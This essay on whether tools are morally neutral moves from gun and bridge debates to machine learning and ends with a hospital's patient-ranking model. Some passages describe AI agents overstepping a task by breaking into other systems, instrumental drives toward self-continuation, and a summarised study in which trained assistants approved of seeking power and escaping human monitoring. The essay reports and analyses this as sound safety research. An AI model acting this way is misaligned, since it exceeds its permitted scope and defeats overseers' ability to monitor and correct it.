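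Both suggestions seem partly right. Descendants of the people the document freed would still have reason to treasure the pen, but not as the pen a president used when he chose to free their ancestors. Suppose instead that Lincoln understood every word and signed, but a fire destroyed the document before anyone acted on it. The pen would then be a reminder of his good judgement, but nobody would owe their freedom to it.

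In the story of the pile of papers, the clerk knew what the document would do. He chose the words and arranged for Lincoln's signature, so his judgement governed the use of both Lincoln's pen and his own. If a museum had room for only one of the two pens, the clerk's might be the better choice.

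## Whether tools are neutral between good and bad uses

Lincoln could have used the pen that signed the Emancipation Proclamation to sign an order returning people to slavery. Many people conclude from cases like this that tools are neutral and only their uses are good or bad, a view philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis. Gorgias took this view of boxing lessons, and the National Rifle Association, a US gun owners' group, turned it into a slogan: "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." Miller writes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that most philosophers of technology now reject the thesis but have not properly answered its main defender, Joseph Pitt.

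### Pitt's case for neutrality

In *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, Pitt (2014) holds that technological objects "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". He accepts that people use guns to kill and that designers have values. But he defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. A gun can't endorse anything, so on this definition it has no values.

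Pitt next argues that nobody can find values in an object by examining it. Suppose a racist official orders a road bridge built too low for buses to pass under. Pitt asks his critics to point to the racism on the blueprint. They can point to the number for the bridge's height, but it looks no more like a value than the number for the roadbed's depth. He sees only bricks, stones and pavement in the finished bridge.

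Pitt relies most on a third argument, that too many people's values go into any product. Engineers, managers and salespeople all make decisions about it, and every decision involves values. The football stadium at his university might stand for the president's wish for prestige, the students' pride or the players' hopes of turning professional. He thinks that saying the stadium contains all these values would tell us nothing.

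Pitt's first argument depends on his definition of a value as an endorsement. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, objects that a value is something people can endorse, such as fairness. On this view, Pitt is right that a gun endorses nothing, but the gun could still promote or threaten something worth endorsing.

The second argument proves too much. It would also show that bridges have no function, because nobody can discover what a bridge is for by weighing its bricks. Heyndels argues that we can't describe artefacts properly without mentioning their functions, and that we can investigate functions empirically. We could ask who ordered a bridge and watch what crosses it to find out what it is for and whether it keeps anyone out. Designers sometimes write their values down. Miller mentions a computer-game environment for teaching girls to program whose design documents list autonomy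 and gender equity.

As for the third argument, one value can stand out even when many people's values went into a thing. The makers of a thumbscrew may have cared about their wages, good metalwork and pleasing the king, but the thumbscrew is good for little except causing pain.

Pitt suspects that people deny neutrality to escape responsibility for what they do. John Danaher, writing for the technology think tank IEET, worries conversely that the neutrality thesis seems to excuse inventors and engineers. Both may be right about people's motives, but neither point shows whether the thesis is true.

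### Having no purposes and favouring none

Even if values exist only in people, a tool with no purposes of its own can still make some people's purposes easier to achieve than others'. For example, a loaded die lands on six more often than a fair one, and a flight of stairs keeps out people in wheelchairs.

Nearly every tool suits some tasks better than others. In an essay for Mere Orthodoxy, Brad Littlejohn points out that a hammer works well on a nail but wrecks a screw. Aquinas similarly said that an axe has an action of its own. But a carpenter can nail together a hospital bed or a gallows, so a hammer's suitability for nails doesn't show that it suits good ends better than bad ones. To show that a tool is not morally neutral, a critic has to show that it helps bad ends more than good ones, or the reverse.

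Stevenson's *Aquinas on Whether Guns Kill People* compares two school attacks from the same day in December 2012. In Connecticut, a man with a semi-automatic rifle killed twenty children and six members of staff. In central China, a man with a knife injured more than twenty children, none of whom died. The attackers may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to believe that their weapons made no difference. Stevenson follows Aquinas in counting both user and instrument as causes, and concludes that we can restrict the sale of rifles without excusing the people who fire them.

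A defender of neutrality can accept all this and reply that a rifle would have been just as effective at stopping the attacker. Whether rifles help bad ends more than good ones then depends on who has them and what those people do. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* makes the related point that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them. This is a reason to judge a tool together with the society that uses it, but it doesn't make the tool neutral in that society.

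### Heidegger on seeing things as resources

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that arguments about good and bad uses missed a more basic problem. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he argued that modern technology is a way of seeing things as resources. To the engineers of a power station on the Rhine, the river is a supply of water pressure. People may come to see forests as stocks of timber, and then one another as stocks of labour. He thought that calling technology neutral made people blind to this, presumably because they then think only about what they use it for.

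An old Chinese story, which Kroes and Verbeek retell in their introduction, expresses a similar worry. A traveller meets a gardener who climbs into a well and carries water out in his arms. The traveller tells him about a lever that could fill a hundred ditches a day. The gardener already knows about such devices but is ashamed to use them, because his teacher said people who use machines develop "a machine heart". He has no objection to watering gardens, so a better use for the lever would not satisfy him.

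The best reply is that this worry is too general. Pitt refuses to discuss "Technology" with a capital T and asks about particular technologies instead. If Heidegger is right, a surgeon and a torturer may both see a body as material to work on, but we can't tell from this whether a scalpel is better than a thumbscrew. People also treated forests, animals and slaves as resources long before power stations existed. Heidegger could agree, since he thought this outlook came before the machines, but then getting rid of the machines would not end it.

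### Winner and the Long Island bridges

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner gave a more specific example. Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads and parks, built unusually low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Winner claimed that Moses wanted to block buses so that Black New Yorkers, who often had no car, could not easily reach the beaches. If so, the bridges kept people away long after Moses gave his orders, and the drivers who passed under them did not have to share his purpose.

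Bernward Joerges disputed this history in 1999, as did Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper. Critics doubt that Moses chose the height for racist reasons, and it is not clear that the bridges made the beaches impossible to reach by public transport. Heyndels replies that an imaginary bridge would serve equally well as an example, because Pitt claims that tools *cannot* embody values, and one possible counterexample refutes that. Heyndels is right, but city officials who want to know whether their bridges exclude anyone still have to look at the bus routes.

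Pitt replies that even if Winner is right, the racism belonged to Moses and not to the bridges. If a company had responded by designing lower, more economical buses, Moses's values would not be in those buses, even though his bridges had led to them. That is true, but the lower buses would have helped only because the bridges kept taller ones out. The example shows that a bridge's effects depend on what is around it, but that doesn't make the bridge neutral as long as the buses are tall.

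Under Miller's test for cases like this, an object embodies a moral value if a function involves that value, the object needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. He mentions city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from sleeping on them. If the bars have no other good justification, the bench passes the test. A bench with low armrests that help old people stand up would fail, and so would Moses's bridges if low bridges were much cheaper to build. Miller means this only as a sufficient condition, so an object that fails the test might still embody a value.

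### Verbeek and the ultrasound scan

Winner's story depends on a planner with bad intentions, but Peter-Paul Verbeek's main example, the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Verbeek with adding a moral dimension to Don Ihde's work on how technology mediates between people and the world.

An ultrasound scan shows parents their unborn child partly through measurements of its health, such as the thickness of the fold at the back of its neck, which can be a sign of Down's syndrome, so they begin to see the child as a possible patient. Where abortion is available, they may have to decide whether to continue a pregnancy that parents before ultrasound would have continued without knowing anything was unusual. Refusing the scan is now a decision too. Verbeek says nobody developed ultrasound to change decisions about abortion. He concludes that people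 and technologies shape moral decisions together, though he denies that a scanner is a moral agent by itself.

Martin Peterson, who defends neutrality, replies that a mountain also affects what climbers decide, and nobody thinks the mountain has intentions. In his view, things can at most carry the intentions of their designers. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks scanners have intentions, but Verbeek says he does not hold that view. The comparison is still a problem for him, because if influencing decisions is enough to make something non-neutral, mountains and the weather are non-neutral too, and the claim about technology becomes much less interesting. Verbeek's best answer is that people can redesign a scan or change how doctors offer it, so they are responsible for its influence in a way that nobody is responsible for a mountain's.

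Miller raises a different objection, that people experience the same tool in different ways. Verbeek has written that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman. Miller carried a rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. But Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it made him feel like a superhero and that he knew he would sooner or later fire it. So generalising from how a tool feels to one person is risky. This objection is weaker against the ultrasound example, because parents have to accept or refuse the scan however they feel about it.

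### Intended values and effects of use

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes ask when a value belongs to a tool itself. They exclude a knife's usefulness for cutting, because it gives people a reason to use the knife only if they have a reason to cut something. They are looking for a final value, such as safety, that depends on the tool's relations to other things. Lincoln's pen may have a value of this kind because of how Lincoln used it, but they think a tool can also get one from its design, before anyone has used it.

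On van de Poel and Kroes's account, a tool embodies a value if it meets two conditions:

1. The features that its designers gave it can help to achieve that value in suitable circumstances.
2. They can do so because the designers designed the tool for that value.

This lets them separate the value designers intend, the value the tool embodies, and the value people realise by using it. Engineers who try to make a life-saving pacemaker but build one likely to kill people intend a value that the pacemaker does not embody. A speed bump embodies road safety, but on a racing track, where drivers treat it as a test of skill, it may not make anyone safer. Cars pollute because of how engineers designed them, but the engineers did not design them to pollute, so pollution is only a side effect. A side effect counts as an embodied value or disvalue only if the designers aimed at it, as Moses did in Winner's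 version of the story.

Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, thinks this account depends too much on designers' intentions. A designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and nobody can tell which from looking at the wood. Design documents may reveal the reason, but another manufacturer can copy the product for different reasons, and then two physically identical objects could embody different values. Users also find new purposes for things, as when people played religious sermons on portable cassette players. Klenk thinks a tool's values should be able to change with its uses, which this account doesn't allow because the designers' original intentions are fixed.

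Klenk proposes looking at affordances, the actions that a thing makes possible or easy for someone. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term for what an environment offers an animal. For example, a flat, firm surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a small child. On Klenk's account, an object embodies a positive value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that we have reason to welcome, and a negative value if we have reason to oppose that ability. An AK-47 on an uninhabited planet would still afford killing, because someone who went there and picked it up could easily kill with it.

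Almost anything can be used to kill if someone tries hard enough, so Klenk ranks these abilities by how many people would gain them, how likely those people would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. He mentions a film in which a man takes many years to murder his victim with a spoon. The spoon affords killing, but so weakly that it has little or no negative value.

Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish what designers aimed at from a tool's other effects, while Klenk distinguishes what a tool enables people to do from what they actually do with it. The two accounts treat ultrasound differently. Its designers did not aim to bring about new decisions about abortion, so van de Poel and Kroes's account counts these decisions as a side effect. On Klenk's account, the scanner enables parents to find things out and act on them, and that ability is part of what makes the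 scanner good or bad. Klenk says the two accounts are compatible, since a tool might get some values from its designers' intentions and others from what it enables.

Designers' intentions matter most when deciding whether to praise or blame the designers. Klenk's account is more useful to someone choosing a tool, because she needs to know what people will be able to do with the tool. But his account relies on the idea of normal circumstances, which he admits we can define only in terms of our practical interests. A defender of neutrality will say that the values come from those interests rather than from the tool.

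Pitt's defenders can also say that "the dike embodies safety" is just a short way of saying that engineers wanted to keep people safe and built something that does. Miller answers that values in objects matter because objects last. A low bridge can keep buses out when nobody alive wants it to. But Pitt's defenders can also describe this in his terms, by saying that the bridge still has an effect its builder wanted. The dispute may therefore be mostly about the word "embody". Pitt can apply that word only to people and still admit that some tools help bad ends more than good ones, which is what their users need to know.

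### A gun, a sea dike and a scalpel

Klenk calls the AK47 morally bad because it makes killing easy, but that reason is not enough, because killing is sometimes justified in self-defence. On his account, he should ask whether we have reason to oppose giving an easy way to kill to everyone who would get the rifle, and the answer may differ between an army and a city. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, the answer depends on the designers' intentions. Suppose one factory makes a rifle to defend its country and another copies it exactly to arm a death squad. The two rifles could then embody different values. That makes sense as a judgement about the factories, but the rifles are equally dangerous to anyone they are pointed at.

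The sea dike is van de Poel and Kroes's best example. Its function is to protect people from flooding, which is hardly different from keeping them safe. A bread knife may help keep people healthy, but its function is only to cut. Klenk's account fits the dike less neatly, because people don't do anything with a dike while it protects them. Still, the dike enables them to live and farm on low ground. It also enables them to build more houses there, which puts more people in danger if the dike fails. Klenk can count this added danger against the dike itself, but van de Poel and Kroes would have to call it a side effect.

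A scalpel is harder to classify. Van de Poel and Kroes say that a hygrometer, which measures humidity, does not embody the protection of paintings, even if a museum uses it for that, but that a hygrometer designed specially for museums might. A scalpel is designed specially for surgery, so by the same reasoning it may embody the health of patients. The best evidence is its sterility, which is meant to protect the patient and is of little use to a torturer.

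A scalpel's edge is as useful to a torturer as to a surgeon. Heyndels considers a weaker version of the neutrality thesis, on which tools do embody values but the good and bad ones always cancel out. He doubts that values can be added up like this. Even if they could, the scalpel's would probably not cancel out, because losing it would hinder surgery more than torture. A torturer could manage with a kitchen knife or a lit match, but a surgeon would find a scalpel much harder to replace.

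What a scalpel lets someone do also depends on their skill, as in the case of the untrained passer-by. In a similar example from Klenk, Europeans stranded in Greenland could not use the local hunting and fishing tools because they did not know the techniques.

### What a user must know about the tool

Tools favour some ends over others, so a user has to know what her tool makes likely, what it hides and what it measures. If tools were neutral, she would only need to know which ends were good, understand the situation and have the skill to reach those ends.

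Klenk's affordances concern what people can do if they want to, but a tool may also change what they want. An essay from Santa Clara University argues that owning a gun does not compel anyone to kill but can incline the owner to act in certain ways. Suppose a man buys a gun to protect his family. He knows it is wrong to shoot someone in anger and would never plan to. He should still ask what he is likely to do during an argument with the gun in his hand. He may shoot before he has time to think better of it, whereas he might have had that time if he were using his fists.

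Other tools have effects that their users don't notice. Miller thinks some values in technology are effective for this reason. Imagine a park manager who cares about homeless people but orders benches with high bars because the catalogue calls them armrests. She knows that everyone needs somewhere to rest, but she has taken away the only place where some people could sleep. Knowing more about what is good would not have helped her unless it had made her ask who used the old benches at night.

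Measuring instruments can also mislead people by drawing attention to whatever they measure. An ultrasound scan can measure the fold at the back of a child's neck, but not how much the child will enjoy life or how well the family will cope. Parents may know that these things matter more and still give too much weight to the measurement, because it is the only one they have.

A tool sometimes affects the judgement that is supposed to govern its use. Verbeek describes a man with Parkinson's disease whose doctors treated him with an electrode in his brain. His symptoms improved greatly, but he became uninhibited, had affairs and spent too much money. He was not really aware that he had changed until his doctors switched the device off, which left him bedridden again. While it was off, he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could have it switched on and other people could protect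 him from himself. He could make that choice well only because he knew what the device did to him, and he had to make it before the device was on again.

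## Machine learning as an instrument in the debate since 2024

The electrode in the Parkinson's patient's brain affected his judgement but did not make judgements for him. Some organisations now use machine learning for tasks that used to need a person's judgement, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Since 2024, theologians and philosophers have asked whether such a system is still a tool in the way an axe is.

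Machine learning is a way of getting computers to find patterns in data. Davison (2025), in *The Theology of Artificial Intelligence lecture*, explains it with a graph of the heights and weights of children in a school class. Someone who draws a straight line through the points can put the data away and use the line to estimate that a child 148 cm tall weighs about 52 kg. Two numbers define the line. This kind of fitting produces a model, and Davison says the one behind ChatGPT probably has about 200 billion numbers.

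### Davison and the sculptor's chisel

In *Tools are for the worker*, Davison applies Aquinas's theory of instruments to machine learning and gives priority to the people who make and use the models. In an interview with Christ Church, Oxford, he says of instruments that "they don't act; we act with them". If we had to choose, it would be truer to say that the sculptor carved a statue than that the chisel did.

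But Davison also likes Aquinas for recognizing that tools contribute to what people make, leave a trace on it, and let people do things they otherwise could not. One of his examples is a library at Herculaneum whose scrolls were turned into lumps of carbon when Vesuvius erupted. Most of the scrolls that people tried to unroll fell apart. Researchers have now scanned some of the scrolls and used machine learning to trace the rolled-up layers, so scholars can read text that nobody had been able to read since the eruption.

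This use meets all three of Aquinas's conditions for an instrument. The researchers run the program to read the scrolls, the program does its own work in tracing the layers, and that work helps produce something the program could not produce by itself.

The mark a tool leaves on its product can also do harm. Davison mentions systems that recognised the faces of some racial groups less accurately than others, and he connects this with how few people from some groups work on such systems. A sculptor can see where a chisel has slipped, but someone whose own face the system always recognises may never notice that it fails for other people.

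Aquinas's view that a couch resembles the plan in the carpenter's mind fits machine learning less well. Aristotle's smith also knows what pattern his hammer blows should follow, but nobody who trains a model has its billions of numbers in mind. The person training it knows what would count as success, such as a readable line of text, and the computer adjusts the numbers to bring the results closer to it. Her purpose still directs the work, but her knowledge does not guide each step, so she has to check the results much more carefully than a smith who has watched every blow.

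Davison ends with Aquinas's remark that tools are for the worker. He says people should value a tool for its usefulness to whoever uses it, and should develop AI to serve "us and our best goals". But it is not always clear who the worker is. If a company makes a model, a manager buys it and a nurse has to follow its recommendations, the model may suit the manager but make the nurse worse at her job.

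### AI and the common good

Luis Francisco Hernández Sánchez, writing in Oikonomia (2025), asks whether AI could replace people in the search for the common good. He describes the common good as people helping one another to love God and be happy, and goes through the four kinds of cause that Aquinas took from Aristotle:

- The material cause is the human beings who make up a society.
- The formal cause is the order that the commandments to love God and one's neighbour give to their lives.
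- The final cause is the end for which they pursue the common good.
- The efficient cause is whatever brings it about, and here that is mainly people acting by free will.

He says AI cannot be the material or the final cause, because only human beings seek fulfilment. At best it can be an instrumental efficient cause, a tool that assists people under human direction. For example, it could help doctors fit treatments to particular patients or take over routine work in food production. He thinks people can concentrate better on love, virtue and justice once they have enough to eat.

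He also worries that people will hand over so much of their thinking that they lose the ability to think critically and choose freely. A tool that had this effect would weaken the agent who is supposed to direct it. He proposes that people keep using their intellects without help, so that they do not come to depend on any tool.

Hernández Sánchez accepts that some AI systems may be so fast and complex that they work "on their own". He declines to discuss whether they would be agents, because he thinks they differ in kind from human beings anyway. This leaves a gap in his account, because a system that nobody directs is not an instrument by Aquinas's definition, and Hernández Sánchez cannot count it as a principal cause if it has no will. He sensibly says that people should strictly regulate or remove systems that become obstacles, but this doesn't explain what those systems are.

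### The pope's case against judging only the use

In his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching, Leo XIV makes three claims about AI that are relevant to comparing it with tools. The first is that AI systems have no moral conscience. He says they can imitate advice and sympathy, but they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences.

Leo's second claim is that even developers have only a limited understanding of how their systems work. He calls the systems more "cultivated" than "built" because developers set up a framework in which the system grows and do not design every detail.

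His third claim is that AI is not morally neutral. Every technical tool, he says, embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise, and how to classify people. A system that treats some lives as worth less than others already applies a bad standard, whatever its user intends. So people have to examine the design and the data as well as the user's purpose.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. People often don't know how useful tools work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they could do so safely because they had seen its effects in a great many patients. Partial understanding is more worrying when a system is new, changes often, or has harmed someone who wants to know why.

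The third claim is also narrower than it sounds. A thermometer measures only a patient's temperature, and nobody calls it unjust. What it leaves out becomes a moral matter when someone uses the reading to decide who gets a bed. Pitt, who thinks that only people have values, could attribute the bad standard to the designers and still agree with Leo's main point, that a kind user would treat people unjustly by following the system.

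Leo then considers "alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. He says a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide its morality, because their views would become an "invisible infrastructure" for everyone else. He wants people to be able to discuss these systems' ethical standards openly and judge them by shared standards of social justice.

A wise few might choose better standards than a public debate would. But the people who used the system would then do the right things without knowing why they were right, like travellers who have been told the road to Larissa, and they couldn't notice when the few made a mistake. That is a good reason for open discussion, though discussion may still reach the wrong answer, because a whole society can agree on something unjust.

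Some Catholic writers have objected to describing AI as a tool. Leo XIV had earlier called AI "above all else a tool", partly to counter exaggerated claims that it rivals human beings. In March, Reilly (2026) replied in *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More* that this description leaves a great deal out. Leo partly agrees in the encyclical, which appeared two months later. He writes that technology is "not simply a tool", because it begins to determine what matters to people once they judge everything by efficiency.

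### Whether AI systems have purposes or make choices

A model that estimates weight from height clearly has no more agency than a scalpel. This is less obvious for an AI agent, a system that people give a goal and leave to work out the steps. An agent told to look for weaknesses in one company's computers might break into another company's computers to get something it needs for the job, although nobody told it to.

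Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, holds that even advanced AI systems are artefacts that get their ends from outside, from the people who design, train and deploy them. An oak grows and reproduces by its own nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. The people who give an AI system its ends may want different things. For example, a company might train a chatbot to keep users talking, while a clinic that deploys it wants patients to get an answer and stop chatting.

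Fourie then tries to explain "instrumental goals", such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, which help with almost any task. He uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. If a saw is to cut wood, it has to be made of something hard, such as iron. Likewise, a system has to keep running for a month to finish a task that takes a month, even if no one has given it a wish to survive. Fourie adds that other behaviour of this kind may arise by accident from interactions between training, users' requests and the surrounding equipment. He concludes that people should expect to manage these tendencies rather than eliminate them.

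His account explains how a system could resist its user even if all its purposes came from people. But this does not rule out agency, because a system that works out its own steps is choosing between means, even if someone else chose the end. Aristotle's look-out is also on watch because the pilot put him there, and the pilot still depends on his judgement. In his work on analogy, Davison thinks that words like "remember" and "solve" apply to computers in a sense that is neither the same as ours nor completely different, and "choose" may be another such word. For the user, it matters most whether the system will stop when she changes her mind.

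Hypothetical necessity also depends on someone's choice of end. A saw has to be hard if it is to cut wood, but a carpenter can decide not to saw. Developers can likewise give a system a shorter task, or no task that involves acting on the world. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and his colleagues proposed something like this in 2025 under the name "Scientist AI". Their system would explain what people observe and would not take actions to imitate or please anyone. One part would generate theories about the world, another would answer questions from them, and both would estimate their own uncertainty. The researchers hope it could speed up science and act as a check on AI agents.

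A system like this would be more like an ordinary tool than an agent is. Its users would make all the choices, and a torturer could question it as easily as a surgeon could. Someone could also write a short program that asked it what to do next and carried out each answer. The combination would behave like an agent, even though the question-answering part had not changed.

### An obedient assistant and a virtuous one

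Another approach is to keep the agent and train it to be obedient or good. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, compared these two aims in a series of experiments. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a set of principles called a constitution. A model first answers a request, such as how to steal one's grandfather's wallet. A second model uses the constitution to criticise and rewrite the answer, and the developers train an assistant on the rewritten answers.

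The researchers wrote three constitutions. The "virtuous" one drew on Aristotle's ethics and told the assistant to pursue excellence, honesty, temperance and justice, and to value its autonomy and dignity. The "subordinate" one drew on Aristotle's account of natural slaves in the *Politics* and told the assistant to recognise human authority, obey, care for humanity and accept the function people gave it. The third, used as a baseline, was a general list of principles for a helpful and harmless assistant.

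They first trained a fairly small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution, and later checked the main results on two larger models. In some experiments they started from an assistant with the general training and gave it increasing amounts of the virtuous or the subordinate training, to see which way its behaviour changed.

They then looked for ordinary misuse, such as helping someone make weapons, harass people or spread false information. They also looked for existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival or future of humanity, by testing whether the assistants approved of aims like gaining power and escaping constant human monitoring, and whether they acted accordingly in realistic tasks. The concern was what would happen if a far more powerful system had the same tendencies, since no assistant in the study was capable enough to threaten humanity.

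The more virtuous training an assistant received, the more of these risky attitudes and actions it showed, and the subordinate assistants showed the fewest. All three kinds of training tended to make the assistants safer against ordinary misuse, but the virtuous ones did especially well and the subordinate ones remained the easiest to misuse. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off, because an assistant that always defers to people will also defer to people with bad aims.

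The result about the subordinate assistants is what we would expect from the comparison with tools. The more a user's judgement determines what an assistant does, the more the results depend on whether that judgement is good. Socrates made a similar point when he said that powerful assets do more harm in ignorant hands.

The result about the virtuous assistants is less secure, because it depends on what the researchers put into those assistants' constitution. An assistant trained to value its autonomy will naturally be less accepting of constant monitoring. Aristotle's virtues could also support deference, since a person with practical wisdom knows when someone else is better placed to decide. An assistant whose makers only partly understand it has good reason to accept being checked. A constitution that stressed this might have produced a different result. The researchers say that the trade-offs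 they found depend on their choice of methods and principles.

Third, they note that some philosophers think AI systems may soon have interests of their own. If so, training these systems to be like Aristotle's slaves might be bad for them. The experiments can't show whether this is true, since they measured only what the assistants said and did. Ober and Tasioulas would avoid the problem by building only tools that have no such interests.

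The study also illustrates Leo's worry about who decides. Three researchers wrote three constitutions and got three assistants with noticeably different morals from the same model. When a virtuous assistant refuses to help steal a wallet, the judgement of whoever wrote its constitution has partly replaced the thief's judgement of the end. That is welcome in this case, but it would be less welcome if the assistant refused to tell a surgeon where to cut because the question mentioned a throat.

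### A hospital that ranks its patients

Many models much simpler than these assistants still need a well-informed user. Suppose a hospital has two hundred seriously ill patients living at home and a nurse who can visit ten of them a day. The hospital buys a model that ranks the patients by their chance of an emergency admission in the next thirty days, and the nurse visits the top ten. She is skilled and kind, and wants her visits to prevent suffering.

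Her aim is to prevent harm, but the model predicts admissions. Fourie passes on a list from Pan and colleagues of three ways in which a measure can differ from the aim behind it, and all of them could occur here:

- The measure may give the right things the wrong weight. A model that scored both pain and admissions might count a year of pain as less than one night in hospital.
- It may use one thing to stand for another. Admissions stand for need in this model, but a patient who is afraid of hospitals may need help badly and never come in.
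- It may cover too little. The records may leave out admissions to other hospitals, and the model ignores anything that happens after the thirtieth day.

Even with a perfect prediction, the nurse could visit the wrong people if visits help one kind of patient much more than another.

| | Chance of admission without a visit | Chance of admission with a visit | Admissions prevented by ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|
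| Very ill patients | 60% | 55% | 0.5 |
| Moderately ill patients | 30% | 10% | 2 |

The model ranks the very ill patients first because they are more likely to be admitted. If the nurse wants to prevent admissions, she should visit the moderately ill ones. She might still visit the very ill because they are frightened and in pain, which is a good reason, but the model's ranking is not based on it.

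The model will also make mistakes, and an average can hide them. Suppose that of a hundred patients who will have an emergency, eighty live near the hospital and twenty live far away and have usually gone somewhere closer. The hospital has few records of emergencies among the distant patients, so the model gives high scores to only four of them, compared with seventy-two of the nearby patients. The supplier can truthfully say that the model finds 76% of emergencies, even though it finds 90% of those among nearby patients and only 20% of those among distant ones.

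Some errors appear only over time. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti points out that machine learning relies on the assumption that the world will not change so drastically that the past stops being a guide to the future. A new drug or the closure of a local clinic could make last year's patterns misleading. Past patterns can also mislead when they reflect the care patients received. If nurses used to watch patients with a certain lung disease very closely, few of those patients will have had emergencies, and the model may rank them low. If the nurses then stop visiting, these patients will start having emergencies.

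For their view of the good to govern the ranking, the staff therefore need to know:

1. what the visits are for, and which patients should come first if the ranking did its job perfectly;
2. what the model predicts, from which records, and where this differs from what the visits are for;
3. which patients the model tends to miss, and how often, for each group as well as on average;
4. whether it is worse to visit someone who didn't need it or to miss someone who did;
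5. whether the patients or their treatment have changed since the developers collected the data;
6. how to overrule the ranking, and who has to answer for it if it goes wrong.

They don't need to understand the model's inner workings for any of this. They can learn most of it by comparing old rankings with what later happened to the patients. But a patient who asks why she was left off the list deserves a better answer than a score, and Leo is right that somebody must be able to justify the decision and correct it if it was wrong.

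The nurse doesn't have to know all six things if she can rely on colleagues who do. A statistician can check the errors for each group, and the doctors can say which mistakes are worse. But if each of them assumes that someone else has compared the measure with the aim, then even if they all care about the patients, the ranking isn't guided by anyone's view of the good.

Knowing these things is not enough if the nurse can't act on them. She might see that a man far down the list lives a long way off and has stopped answering his telephone. Her judgement decides when he is visited only if the hospital lets her move him up. If the manager has forbidden any changes, the decision is his, and he has never heard of the man. Even if she is free to change the list, after a year of sensible rankings she might lose the habit and stop reading the patients' notes, and then she would not find out that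 he had stopped answering.
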